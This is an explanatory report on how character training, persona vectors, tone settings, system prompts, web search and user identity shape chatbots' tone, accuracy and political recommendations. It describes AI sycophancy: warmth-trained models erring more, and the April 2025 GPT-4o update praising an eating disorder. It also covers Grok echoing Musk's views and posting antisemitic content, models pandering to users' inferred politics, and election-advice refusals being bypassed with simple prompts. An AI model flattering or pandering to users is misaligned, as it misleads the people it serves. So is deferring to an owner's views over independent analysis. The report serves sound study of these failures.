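Those tastes can favour agreement. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in the journal Science, which found that chatbots giving advice were on average 49 per cent more likely than people to affirm the user's existing view. Participants preferred the flattering models to franker ones, even when the flattery came with bad advice.

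### Training a character on purpose

Developers also deliberately shape an assistant's manner, a practice they call character training. Anthropic has said it wants Claude to be curious, open-minded and thoughtful, and to have a warm relationship with users. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should be empathetic and engaging but not sycophantic. An annotator ranking two sympathetic answers must judge where empathy becomes sycophancy.

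Neither company discloses its full method, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one that others can run. The researchers trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, to take on each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

The method has three steps. First, the researchers write roughly ten first-person statements that describe the character. The humorous persona's list, for example, includes being willing to tease the user gently. Second, a larger model reads the list and answers a set of prompts in character, while the small model answers the same prompts in its usual way. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation to train the small model to favour the in-character answers. Third, the small model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds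 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers fine-tune it on all of these.

The third step makes the character more stable. In one test, the original Llama model answered a question in its ordinary manner, and the trained version then continued the conversation. A classifier was used to identify the intended persona from the continuation. It scored 0.79 for models trained only through the second step and 0.95 for those trained through the third, where 1 is a perfect score.

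Character training can also reduce differences between models. Researchers repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which it had chosen. An AI judge inferred the choice from the model's answer, and the researchers used thousands of these choices to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona.

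Maiya and colleagues conclude that their method changes a model's manner more than the content of its answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama model simply declined. The sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one compared the body to a river carving stone, but neither told the user where to buy steroids.

The researchers' own accuracy tests suggest an exception. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.4 per cent with the loving persona and to 47.9 per cent with a persona devoted to human flourishing. The researchers describe only the malicious persona's losses as notable, and those were intended, since it was told to give misleading advice. Llama's and Gemma's scores changed by no more than three points with the two benevolent personas, so the drop may be specific to Qwen.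 It still matters, because the test measures truthfulness and the flourishing persona was supposed to tell people hard truths.

### Persona vectors

A developer can also change a model's manner without retraining it. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, act on the network's internal activity while it writes. Lambert describes how to make one from nothing more than a written description of a trait. Researchers collect the network's activity when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

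persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the network's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Jalal-Kamali used a similar technique to make Llama ask more or fewer clarifying questions. Developers can also use the vector to monitor traits, for example to check whether a model is becoming more flattering during fine-tuning.

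Steering of this kind is harder to control than training. An AI judge in Maiya and colleagues' study rated the character-trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. When a user suggested that vaccines were a way for doctors to make money, the model trained to be sarcastic mocked the user's research, while the steered one produced a stream of capital letters and a hyphenated word dozens of syllables long.

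### Settings that users can change

Users can choose some aspects of ChatGPT's tone. *ChatGPT Now Lets Indian Users Pick From Eight Personality Presets* (Arora, 2025) lists the options as of December 2025: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Later that month, OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and lists, and emoji, each of which can be set to more, less or default (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*). In October 2026, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) still counted five tone settings, which matches the preset menu plus the four newer controls.

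The settings don't fully determine the tone. According to OpenAI, a saved memory that the user prefers serious replies, or an instruction during the conversation, can override a playful preset. The default tone also changes, even for people who have never opened the settings. Mirchandani (2026) reports in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in June 2026 to make it more conversational.

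OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* tells users they can adjust the "vibe" and keep the same capabilities. That assumes tone and content are separate, which experiments on warmth call into question.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies, taken from 1,617 real conversations with people, to sound warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the warmer replies: two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o. They tested the original and warm versions of each model with questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

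The warm versions made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, and warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the worse conditions rather than the average. The gap in error rates grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France is London.

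The errors affected substance as well as phrasing. A summary on the Oxford Internet Institute's website cites the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models label it a hoax, but a warm model described coughing as "an interesting response".

Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers checked whether something besides warmth explained the warm models' mistakes. These models did about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop on one test for the smallest Llama, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in error rates. In the most useful check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates for these models ranged from 3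 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes.

The rewritten replies that Ibrahim and colleagues used to create warmth contained validating language as well as friendly words. A model trained on validation might learn to agree, and a purely friendly style might do less harm. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and they don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) fine-tuned four small models on disagreeable user messages paired with warm, calming replies. The models became warmer and harder to talk into harmful answers. That study was mainly about safety, so it doesn't show that the same data would prevent factual errors.

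Instructions can have a similar effect to training. When the researchers asked for warmth in a system prompt instead, accuracy also fell, though by less and not in every test. The largest drops, of 12 and 14 points in two models, came when users stated false beliefs. The researchers did not test ChatGPT's own warmth control, which may be milder, but their results give some reason to doubt that such a control changes only the tone.

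### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers on several things, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

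OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release checks didn't include a test for it. The company went with the positive results and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

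The new model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT praised the disorder. Rewording the reply would not have corrected this, because what the assistant endorsed had changed.

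On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that supports a bad decision, because the rating records how the reply feels at the time.

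The episode fits the warmth study's findings, and it happened in a product with a very large number of users. The testers who complained about tone had noticed a symptom of the problem. However, it wasn't a controlled experiment, because several things changed at once, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

### When manner changes the stated view

Most of this evidence concerns facts and personal advice, where warmth did harm by making models more willing to accept what the user already believed. Warmth could affect opinions in the same way. A warm assistant might tell a supporter of assisted dying that the law should allow it and an opponent that it should not. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test political questions, though they found early signs that warm models also affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice.

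A blunt manner poses a different risk, which is that it can lead a model to give a verdict on a contested question instead of surveying the arguments. Part of this effect may come from brevity, as with GPT-5.5 under The Washington Post's word limit. A user who asks for short, direct replies could see something similar without having mentioned politics. Bluntness needn't reduce accuracy on questions of fact, since the cold models stayed about as accurate as the originals.

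Training a model to be opinionated about one subject can make it more likely to give opinions on others. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on strong opinions about sports teams. Their political answers then differed from the original model's on many questions, but in no consistent partisan direction. One possible explanation in the study is that the models had learned to express opinions in general, whereas the original usually denied having any. If so, the training mainly changed whether the models gave opinions, and the particular positions they took were incidental.

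Giving an assistant a character can also affect its opinions. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which people argued about whether to prioritize future generations or people alive today. In one version, the characters from elite universities always defended future generations, and the others defended people alive today. A second version swapped the positions. The assistant's stated beliefs shifted towards whichever position the elite characters held. Both versions included arguments for both positions, so the speakers' status caused the shift. A developer who wants an assistant to sound like a professor could therefore also give it some of the opinions that professors express in the training text.

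There is no obvious way for emoji, headings or jokes to change an assistant's opinions, and changing them probably changes only its manner. The sarcastic and poetic Llama models still refused to help with steroids, as the original model did. But a setting that makes an assistant more supportive or more decisive also affects whether it contradicts the user and whether it takes a side.

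## System prompts, web search and other parts of the product

Training sets a model's weights, but its answers also depend on the text that the product adds to the user's question. In outline:

probability of an answer = f(weights; system prompt + retrieved pages + conversation)

A developer who edits the system prompt or switches on web search changes the probabilities of different replies without retraining the model. If a model opens 15 per cent of its replies about assisted dying with "Yes", adding an instruction to give a verdict in the first sentence could make "Yes" the usual opening. Filters block whole messages or replies without changing these probabilities.

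A study of the November 2026 American midterm elections shows how much these parts can matter. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in races for Congress and state governor. It sent the question through the companies' APIs on 21 October, with web search on. The prompt demanded one name and told the model not to hedge or list both sides, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. It named the race but not the candidates.

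The main sample in 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), had 479 races, and each model answered three times per race. The counts below come from that source or follow from its figures by subtraction.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

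Excluding refusals and minor candidates, GPT named Democrats in 97 per cent of its answers and Grok named Republicans in 92 per cent. These headline figures fall to 75 and 66 per cent when all answers are counted. The two models named the same candidate in fewer than a tenth of the races. When the researchers asked the consumer apps the question, both ChatGPT and Grok declined to recommend anyone.

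### A few lines in Grok's system prompt

A change to one line of a system prompt reaches every user at once. Instructions alone can also make a model much more persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Prompting made the models up to 27 per cent more persuasive, about half the gain from the best post-training.

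The clearest examples of a prompt changing stated views come from Grok. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. In a statement that Neowin reproduces, Grok's developer, xAI, said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI did not disclose who was responsible.

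The second episode began with a change that xAI did intend. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, over the 4 July weekend xAI added instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages. xAI later blamed its system prompt, including a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

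A third problem, also in July 2025, involved both the prompt and web search. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about language models, quotes xAI's explanation. When a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But because it identified itself as Grok 4 from xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic and aligned its answer with that. When asked for its surname, it also searched the web, found a viral joke in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and repeated the name. xAI responded by editing the prompt again. The most relevant new line began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

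The May episode is the best evidence of the three that a prompt can change an assistant's stated views, because the behaviour appeared suddenly and xAI traced it to a single edit. The July episode is harder to attribute to the prompt alone, because Musk had just announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", which could mean new weights as well as new instructions. None of the three was a controlled experiment, and the explanations come from xAI, whose own product had failed. However, xAI had little reason to invent an explanation that blamed its own staff or instructions.

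### What outsiders can read of the prompts

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major companies doing this at the time. Published prompts let outsiders compare an assistant's answers with its instructions, and a history of edits shows what changed and when.

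That history is only useful if it is complete. Willison searched the published prompts for the line xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts and did not find it. The company was copying new prompts to the public page by hand, and he suggested automating the updates.

The prompts were still online in May 2026, when SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* described the files as templates for several features, including the main chat assistant, summaries of deep searches and a function called "Grok Explain". Software fills in a template before the model reads it, so even an accurate public file may differ from the text used in a given conversation. xAI's description of the collection mentions the chat assistant and the bot on X, but not the API, which Convovo used.

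Convovo had written no system prompt, but UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that each API request to Grok still contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That would be roughly 900 words in English, about fifty times the length of the line xAI blamed in July 2025. Parikh thinks the tokens may be hidden instructions, according to Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* ("Grok for the Republicans, GPT for the Democrats"), but nobody outside xAI knows where the text comes from or how much it affects the answers. It could just be a description of the search tool. xAI did not comment before the report's deadline.

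So the API doesn't always give access to the model alone, and Convovo's results for Grok describe the model together with about 900 words of unknown text. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating hidden steering of this kind as possible consumer fraud when a company uses it to move a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives". The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* objects that this would let the Trump administration decide what counts as ideological.

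### How search results enter an answer

When an assistant searches the web, the model writes a query, a search engine returns a list of pages, and software adds text from some of them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer. A political lean can therefore enter through the query, the ranking of the results, the pages themselves, or how the model weighs the text.

Convovo's two models began by searching for different information. GPT more often searched for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Parikh also found that GPT looked up Democratic candidates more often and sometimes overlooked their Republican opponents, while Grok was more likely to search for both.

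The models also cited different pages. Grok cited non-partisan reference sites such as Ballotpedia, but it also cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 per cent and X in 41 per cent. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three, so commercial agreements may affect which pages its models use.

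The content of the pages also seems to have mattered. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment, a pattern that a fixed preference for one party would not produce.

Web search can affect chatbots' answers in ways that have little to do with anyone's politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research which found that, in Georgia's Senate race, chatbots repeatedly cited the website of the Democrat Jon Ossoff because its pages on the issues were detailed and clearly labelled. Some campaigns now write pages specifically for chatbots to pick up. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that chatbots generally shifted to less trustworthy websites when researchers asked about accusations that candidates'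 opponents had made. A user who repeats an attack on a candidate may therefore get worse sources than one who asks what the candidate stands for.

### Separating the model from its sources

At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh reran 30 races with search off to find out how much of the difference came from search. This time he gave the models the candidates' names. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined in five. Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three.

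Parikh concludes that GPT "has mostly decided already" and that its preference is in the weights, while search terms and sources determine Grok's result. The claim about GPT is well supported, because the model chose Democrats about as consistently without retrieved pages as with them. The claim also fits The Washington Post's test, in which an earlier GPT model gave only the left-leaning side on most questions. Many candidates for Congress are obscure, so without search GPT may have had little information except the candidates' parties.

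The conclusion about Grok is less secure, because a refusal doesn't show which candidate the model would have picked. The retrieved pages may have swayed a model that had no strong preference, or they may only have given Grok enough material to stop refusing, after which a preference in the weights or the hidden tokens decided the choice. The search-off test can't distinguish these explanations. The model also writes the search queries, which makes its influence harder to separate from that of the pages. If Grok looks up crime and immigration because of its training, its conservative sources are partly a result of the model.

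Thirty races is also a small sample. With 27 refusals out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent. 林 reports that Convovo has since repeated the test on all 479 races. Grok refused all three times in 441 of them, and GPT did so in 43. The larger run removes most of the doubt about how often Grok refuses, but it still changed two things at once by removing search and listing the candidates' names and parties in the prompt.

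Other results make it seem less likely that Grok has a strong built-in preference for the right. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 split its one-sided answers almost evenly between left and right. In Spain, researchers sent 1,220 questions to five assistants in January 2026. Each question named a concern, such as housing, and asked for a party recommendation. UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports that every platform, including Grok, recommended the Socialist party, PSOE, most often. These results come from earlier releases and different elections, so they don't show what Grok 4.7 would do. But they are easier to explain if Grok's choices depend heavily on the material it finds in each country.

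A better test would keep the model the same and change only the pages it reads. *MillStone* (2025) does this with nine models, giving them arguments for opposite sides of controversial issues and measuring how far each model's stance moves. Miyazaki and Hall varied the source during Japan's February 2026 election by running Grok 4.1 Fast with ordinary web search alone and with X added. They gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles and asked them to recommend a party. According to a summary from Stanford APARC, the voters' policy positions were overwhelmingly the main influence on the recommendations. Convovo's prompt included no such positions, which left far more room for the sources, or the model's own lean, to influence the answer.

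### Refusals in the apps

OpenAI responded to the Convovo study by saying that the API "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". Its spokesperson pointed out that the prompt explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that the researchers had noted that ChatGPT refused to give one. This is a fair description of ordinary use. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked election questions in their own accounts just before the vote. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

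The reply doesn't cover other companies' products. A business that builds a news or advice service on the API might not add the safeguards that ChatGPT has. Its customers' situation would then be closer to Convovo's than to a ChatGPT user's.

The refusals are also easy to get around. When Parikh bypassed them with simple prompts, the apps' recommendations largely matched his API results. NPR reporters tested five apps while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York. All five apps declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and, as the liberal voter, asked for a quick list of the most left-leaning candidates. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI supplied lists for both the liberal and the conservative voter, while Gemini still declined. Researchers who reviewed the transcripts call this a "leaky refusal".

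NPR's lists differ from Convovo's, though, because finding the most left-leaning candidate on a ballot is mostly a matter of fact, and an assistant can do it without preferring anyone. Convovo gave the models no information about the voter, so the choice had to come from the model, its instructions or its sources.

NPR's second attempt got past the refusals, which a filter that blocked every request for voting advice would probably have prevented. The first refusals therefore seem more likely to have come from the model's training or instructions. In some countries, a refusal may also reflect the law. ynet's *מול אותן עמדות, המלצות שונות* ("Same positions, different recommendations") cites a commentary stating that Brazil's electoral court has forbidden chatbots to recommend candidates directly.

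### The same model through the API and the app

Convovo found an obvious gap between the API and the app on one question. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in longer conversations about delusion and conspiracy rather than politics. They studied ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using two API models that OpenAI provides for researchers to evaluate how its chat product behaves.

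Another model, Kimi K2, played a user who was, for example, drawn to a vaccine conspiracy or showing signs of mania. There were 14 opening messages, and each led to a 20-turn conversation with both models through both routes, or 56 conversations in all. For the app, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two of them graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or referring the user to help, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3. The main measure is:

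intensity of a behaviour = sum of its strengths ÷ number of replies

If an assistant flattered the user mildly in 10 of 20 replies and strongly in 2 others, the intensity of its sycophancy would be (10 × 1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 20 = 0.8.

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than through the API, though the gap was smaller. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that a model always looks worse through the API.

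Kirgis and colleagues assume that the underlying models were identical, as OpenAI's documentation implies. If so, the difference came from another part of the product, such as the system prompt, a moderation filter or the router that sends sensitive conversations to a different model. The audit can't show which of these was responsible. It is also small, and the two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 on the overall scores. That makes the modest gap for ChatGPT-5 less certain than the large one for ChatGPT-4o.

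Election researchers reported a different result for Claude, saying that its API and web answers were comparable. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voters' questions and found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of the questions about how to vote. In one case it gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected, in a comment to NPR, that part of the research had used the API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers in a separate internal study. They gave NPR no figures, so it is hard to judge how similar the answers were.

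Both findings could be right, because the gap between API and app probably depends on the behaviour as much as on the company. An assistant that finds an outdated page may repeat a factual error, such as an old registration deadline, in either one. But companies have good reason to add special rules to their apps for users who seem to be losing touch with reality or who want to know how to vote. On contested opinions, the API and app could differ a great deal, because developers often give their apps instructions about political topics.

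### Changes behind the same name

Even when accessed the same way, a model can give different results a few weeks apart. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August benchmark that used the same 14 opening messages. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October the good behaviour outweighed the bad by a similar factor, although the API model's name had not changed.

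ChatGPT-4o gave roughly the same results in both tests, so a difference in their set-up is less likely to explain why ChatGPT-5's results changed. OpenAI probably changed something about ChatGPT-5 between the tests. It could have been the weights, the instructions or the way the system handled requests, but outsiders can't tell which.

Grok has changed even more visibly, though over a longer period and several releases. The conservative site PJ Media (2025) reported that on election day in November 2025, users on X shared screenshots of Grok recommending the Democrat in every race on a sample Virginia ballot. Less than a year later, Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in nine out of ten of its two-party answers. The earlier evidence is anecdotal, and the users' prompts were different from Convovo's.

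xAI, the company behind Grok, became SpaceXAI after SpaceX bought it and was renamed SpaceXSI in October 2026, according to *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence* (2026) ("Now not SpaceXAI but SpaceX Super Intelligence"). That month Musk said that a product called Grok Bot would use other companies' models where they were likely to give the best result. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 among them, so some of Grok Bot's answers may come from Claude.

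## How answers change with the person asking

Two people can get different answers to the same question from the same product because the model's input includes what they have revealed about themselves. Before the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, a voter who describes herself as a liberal Democrat asked Claude for help with her ballot. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), she refined her question by asking for strategic voting options and links to progressive groups. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt.

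Much of this tailoring is ordinary helpfulness. The voter stated her aim, and a conservative with the opposite aim would need different advice. Tailoring becomes sycophancy when the user asks what the assistant thinks or what is true.

### How training rewards agreement

Preference optimisation can make a model sycophantic because raters tend to favour agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite earlier work in which this held even after the researchers had controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. They then work out what training does with that preference. In the idealised case, it multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward:

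new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user repeats a myth about taxes, and the model initially agrees 40 per cent of the time. If agreeing replies get a reward one point higher than correcting ones, the model will agree 64 per cent of the time after training when β is 1, and 83 per cent when β is 2. But a model that initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time would still agree less than 3 per cent of the time when β is 1, so firm knowledge gives some protection.

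The habit of agreeing with the user doesn't inherently favour any political side. On gun control, for example, raters can prefer whichever reply matches the user's view, so including both sides of a debate in the training data doesn't prevent the problem.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer agreeing replies because such replies feel kinder, or because the raters share the user's mistake. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Users rate replies to their own prompts with the thumbs-up button, which contributed to the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

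They also measured how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, and publicly available reward models scored them. Agreement earned the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, so correction scored higher more often than not. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less common on the others. The experiment did not cover opinions, but agreement may score higher more often on a question such as assisted dying, which has no correct answer to reward.

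### What an assistant can learn about a user

An assistant needs some information about a user's politics before it can agree with them, and the most direct source is a label such as "liberal" or "conservative". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models short biographies of invented users along with survey questions on subjects such as immigration and gun control. The eight models with usable results gave liberals and conservatives answers that differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Either the models inferred little about politics from those details, or what they inferred did not affect their answers.

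People also reveal their politics through their opinions, which don't always fit one label. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginian who told ChatGPT that he usually votes for Republicans, except those in the MAGA movement, but is on the left on immigration.

Models can respond quite differently to a user's political label and to the user's opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items about policy. They added a label describing the user's political group, an opinion from the user, both or neither, and AI judges rated each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Switching from left-wing to right-wing labels moved Kimi K2.5's comments 15.8 points to the right, but switching from left-wing to right-wing opinions moved them 5.2 points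 to the left, away from the user. Llama 3.3 70B's comments moved toward the user in both cases, by 4.6 points for labels and 10.3 for opinions. Across the 13 models, those that followed labels more tended to follow opinions less, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Including both a label and an opinion usually had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

In that study, the model was told it was writing an analysis for a user with the given background, which invites some tailoring. A passing remark in a chat would probably affect the answer less. The study also found that slant is harder to notice when the user has given only a label. The share of comments that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9 per cent to 28 per cent when the user gave an opinion, but only to 20 per cent when the user gave a label.

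Apps can carry this information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions that apply to every chat, and the app's memory saves some details and draws on past conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested both features with GPT-4o by giving it four views typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines, without naming a party.

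ChatGPT's memory saved the personas' views unpredictably. It saved nothing when the statements were repeated ten times. It recorded one persona's support for legal abortion after a discussion of eight messages, then saved the same persona's support for diversity programmes immediately. It saved nothing from the other persona's eleven messages in favour of gun rights.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The Republican personas got more answers that mentioned the economy and local matters, while the Democratic personas got more that mentioned democracy and global matters. With so few questions, chance could explain some of the differences. But *AI Pandering* (2026) reports similar behaviour in longer conversations, where ChatGPT and Grok adapted to simulated users who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating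 their ideology. The tendency also appears outside American politics. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) describes a Brazilian study in which all 21 models shifted towards the user's bias.

### Changing only the asker

If a test of political bias doesn't tell the model who is asking, the model may guess, and its score will then partly reflect that guess. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel examined this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, using 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types.

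For each survey question, the Wasserstein distance shows whether a model's answers were closer to those of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning respondents. It measures how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the list of options, to match the other set. With no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three tests.

The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most and put one sentence in front of each: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another version, the speaker was a progressive Democrat. The ranges below cover the six models.

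| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative label lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most of the questions. The progressive label had much less effect. The models moved about eight times as far towards Republicans with the conservative label as they did towards Democrats with the progressive one. This difference persisted when the researchers repeated the questions three more times, so chance variation doesn't explain it.

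Some of the shift may occur because the model treats the sentence as a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this almost certainly plays a part.

### Whether models assume a left-leaning auditor

Törnberg and Schimmel think the result is lopsided because the models already assume that the asker wants a left-leaning answer, so the progressive label adds little. To check, they asked each model which option the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no information about the asker, the models named the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time. The figure was 87 per cent for the declared progressive and 19 per cent for the declared conservative. When the models were asked to describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

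A ceiling effect could produce the same lopsided result without any assumption about the asker. A model that is closer to Democrats on 75 of 100 questions can shift toward them on at most 25 more, but can shift away on 75. The progressive label produced roughly half of the largest possible shift in its direction, and the conservative label produced about 40 to 80 per cent of the largest possible shift in its own, depending on the model. Measured this way, the two effects are much closer in size than a ratio of eight suggests.

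In the study, the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and moved least for the progressive (−0.79). This is evidence against the idea that training has made models resist conservative users, because the most left-leaning models should then have moved least for the conservative. But Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a ceiling would produce both correlations. A model that starts further left has less room to move left and more room to move right. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only six models, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first runs from just below zero to 0.98.

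The other evidence for a left-leaning auditor is mixed. The models rated the unidentified asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is almost in the middle. They may also have named the Democratic option as the one the asker wanted because they thought it was the best answer, especially since they had to give their own answer in the same reply.

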